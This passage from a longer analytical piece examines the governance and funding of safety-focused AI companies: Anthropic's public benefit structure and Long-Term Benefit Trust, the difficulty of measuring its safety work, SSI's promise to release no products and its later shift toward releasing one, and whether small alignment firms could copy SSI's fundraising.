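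In a speech at the stock exchange in November, Amodei went further and promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic's safety policy no longer includes the commitment that would have held the company to this promise.

### A company that must balance, and a trust that can't always decide

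Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like Apollo, Encultured and Goodfire. Delaware law requires its directors to consider the shareholders' interests, the people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

The directors of a public benefit corporation can choose safety over profit, while an ordinary company's directors might fear being sued for doing so. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quoted the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered such doubts.

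The law does much less to force directors to choose safety. Only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance profit with the public purpose, so other people whom a dangerous model might harm can't enforce that purpose. Shareholders are also the least likely to object when a company favors profit, and courts give directors wide discretion.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to fill this gap. It has five trustees, chosen for their knowledge of subjects such as AI safety and national security, who have no financial interest in the trust's single share. They can't sell it, but it lets them elect directors. According to Ortutay, the board's seven seats divide like this:

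| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree |

Anthropic says in its filing that the trust chooses a majority of the board, four of seven directors. In a serious dispute with the founders, though, the trustees can count on only three, because the seventh director is someone both sides accepted. Gadinis also pointed out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions. If they disagree with management, they have to remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority.

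NPR reported that all seven founders, together with a majority vote of the shareholders, could also dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thought the founders and employees might do this if the trustees wanted to delay an advanced model for more testing. Many of those employees now own shares that would lose value if the model were delayed.

Outside investors would struggle to defend the trust. Sharma explained that they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year before they could sue to enforce the trust agreement, and keep them throughout the case. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. At that price, 10% of the votes would probably cost well over $100 billion.

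A stronger trust might not be better, either. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote a paper about what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent board fought with its owner. They warn that people appointed to guard a mission can hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted (Fortune, 2026). For example, Anthropic's trustees might block a release, and the best researchers might then leave for a less careful competitor.

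Mowshowitz expected the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stayed, and the trust to take over after that. He thought the trust looked like a good body for governing a company, but not one for AI safety. If he is right, the arrangement resembles Conjecture's more than it seems. In both companies, the founders kept enough votes to resist their investors, so the research depended mostly on what the founders believed and what they could afford.

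### How much of the work goes to safety?

Measuring how much of Anthropic's staff, computing and published research has gone to safety each year could settle the argument, but the company doesn't seem to publish a regular breakdown of any of these. Its total staff grew from about 160 in mid-2023 to 5,300 at the time of the share sale, though these totals don't show how many people worked on safety.

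Even a good breakdown could mislead. If 40 of the 160 people in 2023 did safety research, and 400 of the 5,300 did in 2026 (the 40 and the 400 are invented), Anthropic could truthfully say that it had ten times as many safety researchers, even though their share of the staff had fallen from 25% to less than 8%. The number of safety researchers is more useful for judging how much safety research gets done, and their share is more useful for judging who is likely to win an argument inside the company.

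It is also hard to decide what counts as safety work. Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team checks new models for abilities that could help cyberattackers, which is clearly safety work but also a normal part of releasing a product. The company told investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so the number of researchers will soon be a poor measure of how much research there is.

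Computing would be a better measure, because experiments on large models need so much of it, but outsiders can't easily check how much a team gets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on superintelligence a fifth of the computing it had secured by then. A year later Fortune reported, based on accounts from former employees, that the team had never received it.

Anthropic has continued to publish interpretability research that it can't sell directly, including work on sparse autoencoders, while selling Claude. Critics are mostly worried about whether this research affects which models the company trains or when it releases them, which paper counts don't measure.

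### SSI's promise to have no products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had been one of Conjecture's first investors. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would "not do anything else up until then". The founders said their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

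Anthropic's leaders thought they needed customers to pay for research on powerful models, while SSI's founders thought customers would distract them from it and said they wanted to "scale in peace".

Investors gave Safe Superintelligence (SSI) $1 billion within three months of its founding. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue or product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

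Sutskever gave a practical reason for avoiding products in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that SSI had more computing power for research than people assumed, because its larger rivals used so much of theirs to serve customers. If a rival has 100 units of computing power and spends 60 on customers and 30 on training its next product, it has 10 left for testing new ideas. A company with only 10 units and no customers can spend the same amount on new ideas. The invented company in the first section faced the same trade-off with staff when it moved five people to a product.

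But in the same interview Sutskever said SSI might not wait if superintelligence took a long time to build. He saw a lot of value in releasing powerful AI where people could see it, because he thought they struggled to imagine it from essays. He also said that any plan, even one that went straight for superintelligence, would involve releasing it gradually. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

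There is a sensible safety argument for releasing systems gradually. Engineers usually make things safer by watching them fail in use and fixing them, and a company that releases nothing until the end has to get its most dangerous product right the first time. Anthropic and OpenAI have defended their own releases with much the same argument. But SSI announced a different plan in 2024, and Sutskever moved towards his competitors' position before he had a product.

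A shortage of money probably didn't force this change, because SSI had raised $2 billion only months earlier. Sutskever also explained his new view in public before SSI acted on it, which counts in his favour. Still, a founder who has raised billions has good reasons to show investors something, and longer timelines are a bigger problem for a company with no income than for one with customers.

By summer 2026 SSI seemed to be preparing a release. In July it got access to Nvidia's latest computing platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker said the company planned to release its first model in August, and late that month a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's backers, praised an unnamed new model that many people took to be SSI's. The company had published no research in two years. Releasing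 anything short of superintelligence would break the letter of the 2024 promise, although Sutskever had warned that this might happen.

SSI's silence also makes it impossible to judge whether freedom from customers led to better safety research. According to 机器之心, SSI meant to develop capabilities and safety together, and Sutskever has spoken about why AI models generalise so much worse than people do. A model that applied human values correctly in new situations would be safer, which was Aligned AI's central idea, and it would also be worth a lot of money.

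### Could a small company copy this?

SSI could raise money without sales mainly because of who founded it. Sutskever had helped start the modern era of neural networks and had spent almost ten years at OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 before it had released a product. Very few people have records like theirs, and most of them earned those records by making AI more capable.

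The possible reward was just as important. An investor who bought shares in SSI at a valuation of $32 billion would need the company to reach $320 billion to make ten times the money, and more if later rounds diluted the shares. Anthropic's shares have shown that an AI developer can be worth several times that, even if $320 billion seems absurd for a company with nothing to sell. Investors in a theory group or a campaign against superintelligence can't hope for a comparable return.

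Some investors also had other reasons to invest. Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both backed SSI in 2025. They sell the computing that such a company needs, so some of their investment could come back as orders. And if the research failed, another developer might still want the researchers. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 without success, but Gross left to join Meta that summer.

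Before it had any sales, Anthropic raised its first $700 million under different conditions. Tallinn and some of its other early backers cared about AI safety and were rich enough to pay for it. A small alignment company might find a backer like that. But Anthropic's costs soon exceeded these backers' fortunes, and Conjecture's fundraising in 2022 suggests they were much less generous to a team without a record of building leading models.

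A small company can copy some of SSI's arrangements. It can keep its founders in control, hire slowly, rent little computing power and tell investors from the start not to expect revenue for several years. Conjecture did at least the first of these, and Gross was also one of its investors. But it couldn't offer investors a believable chance of owning the most valuable technology in the world. SSI's investors were funding safety work tied to a product they could sell, because a superintelligence would have more buyers than any product in history. An alignment company that wants investors to be as patient has to promise to build superintelligence, the technology whose dangers it was founded to address.
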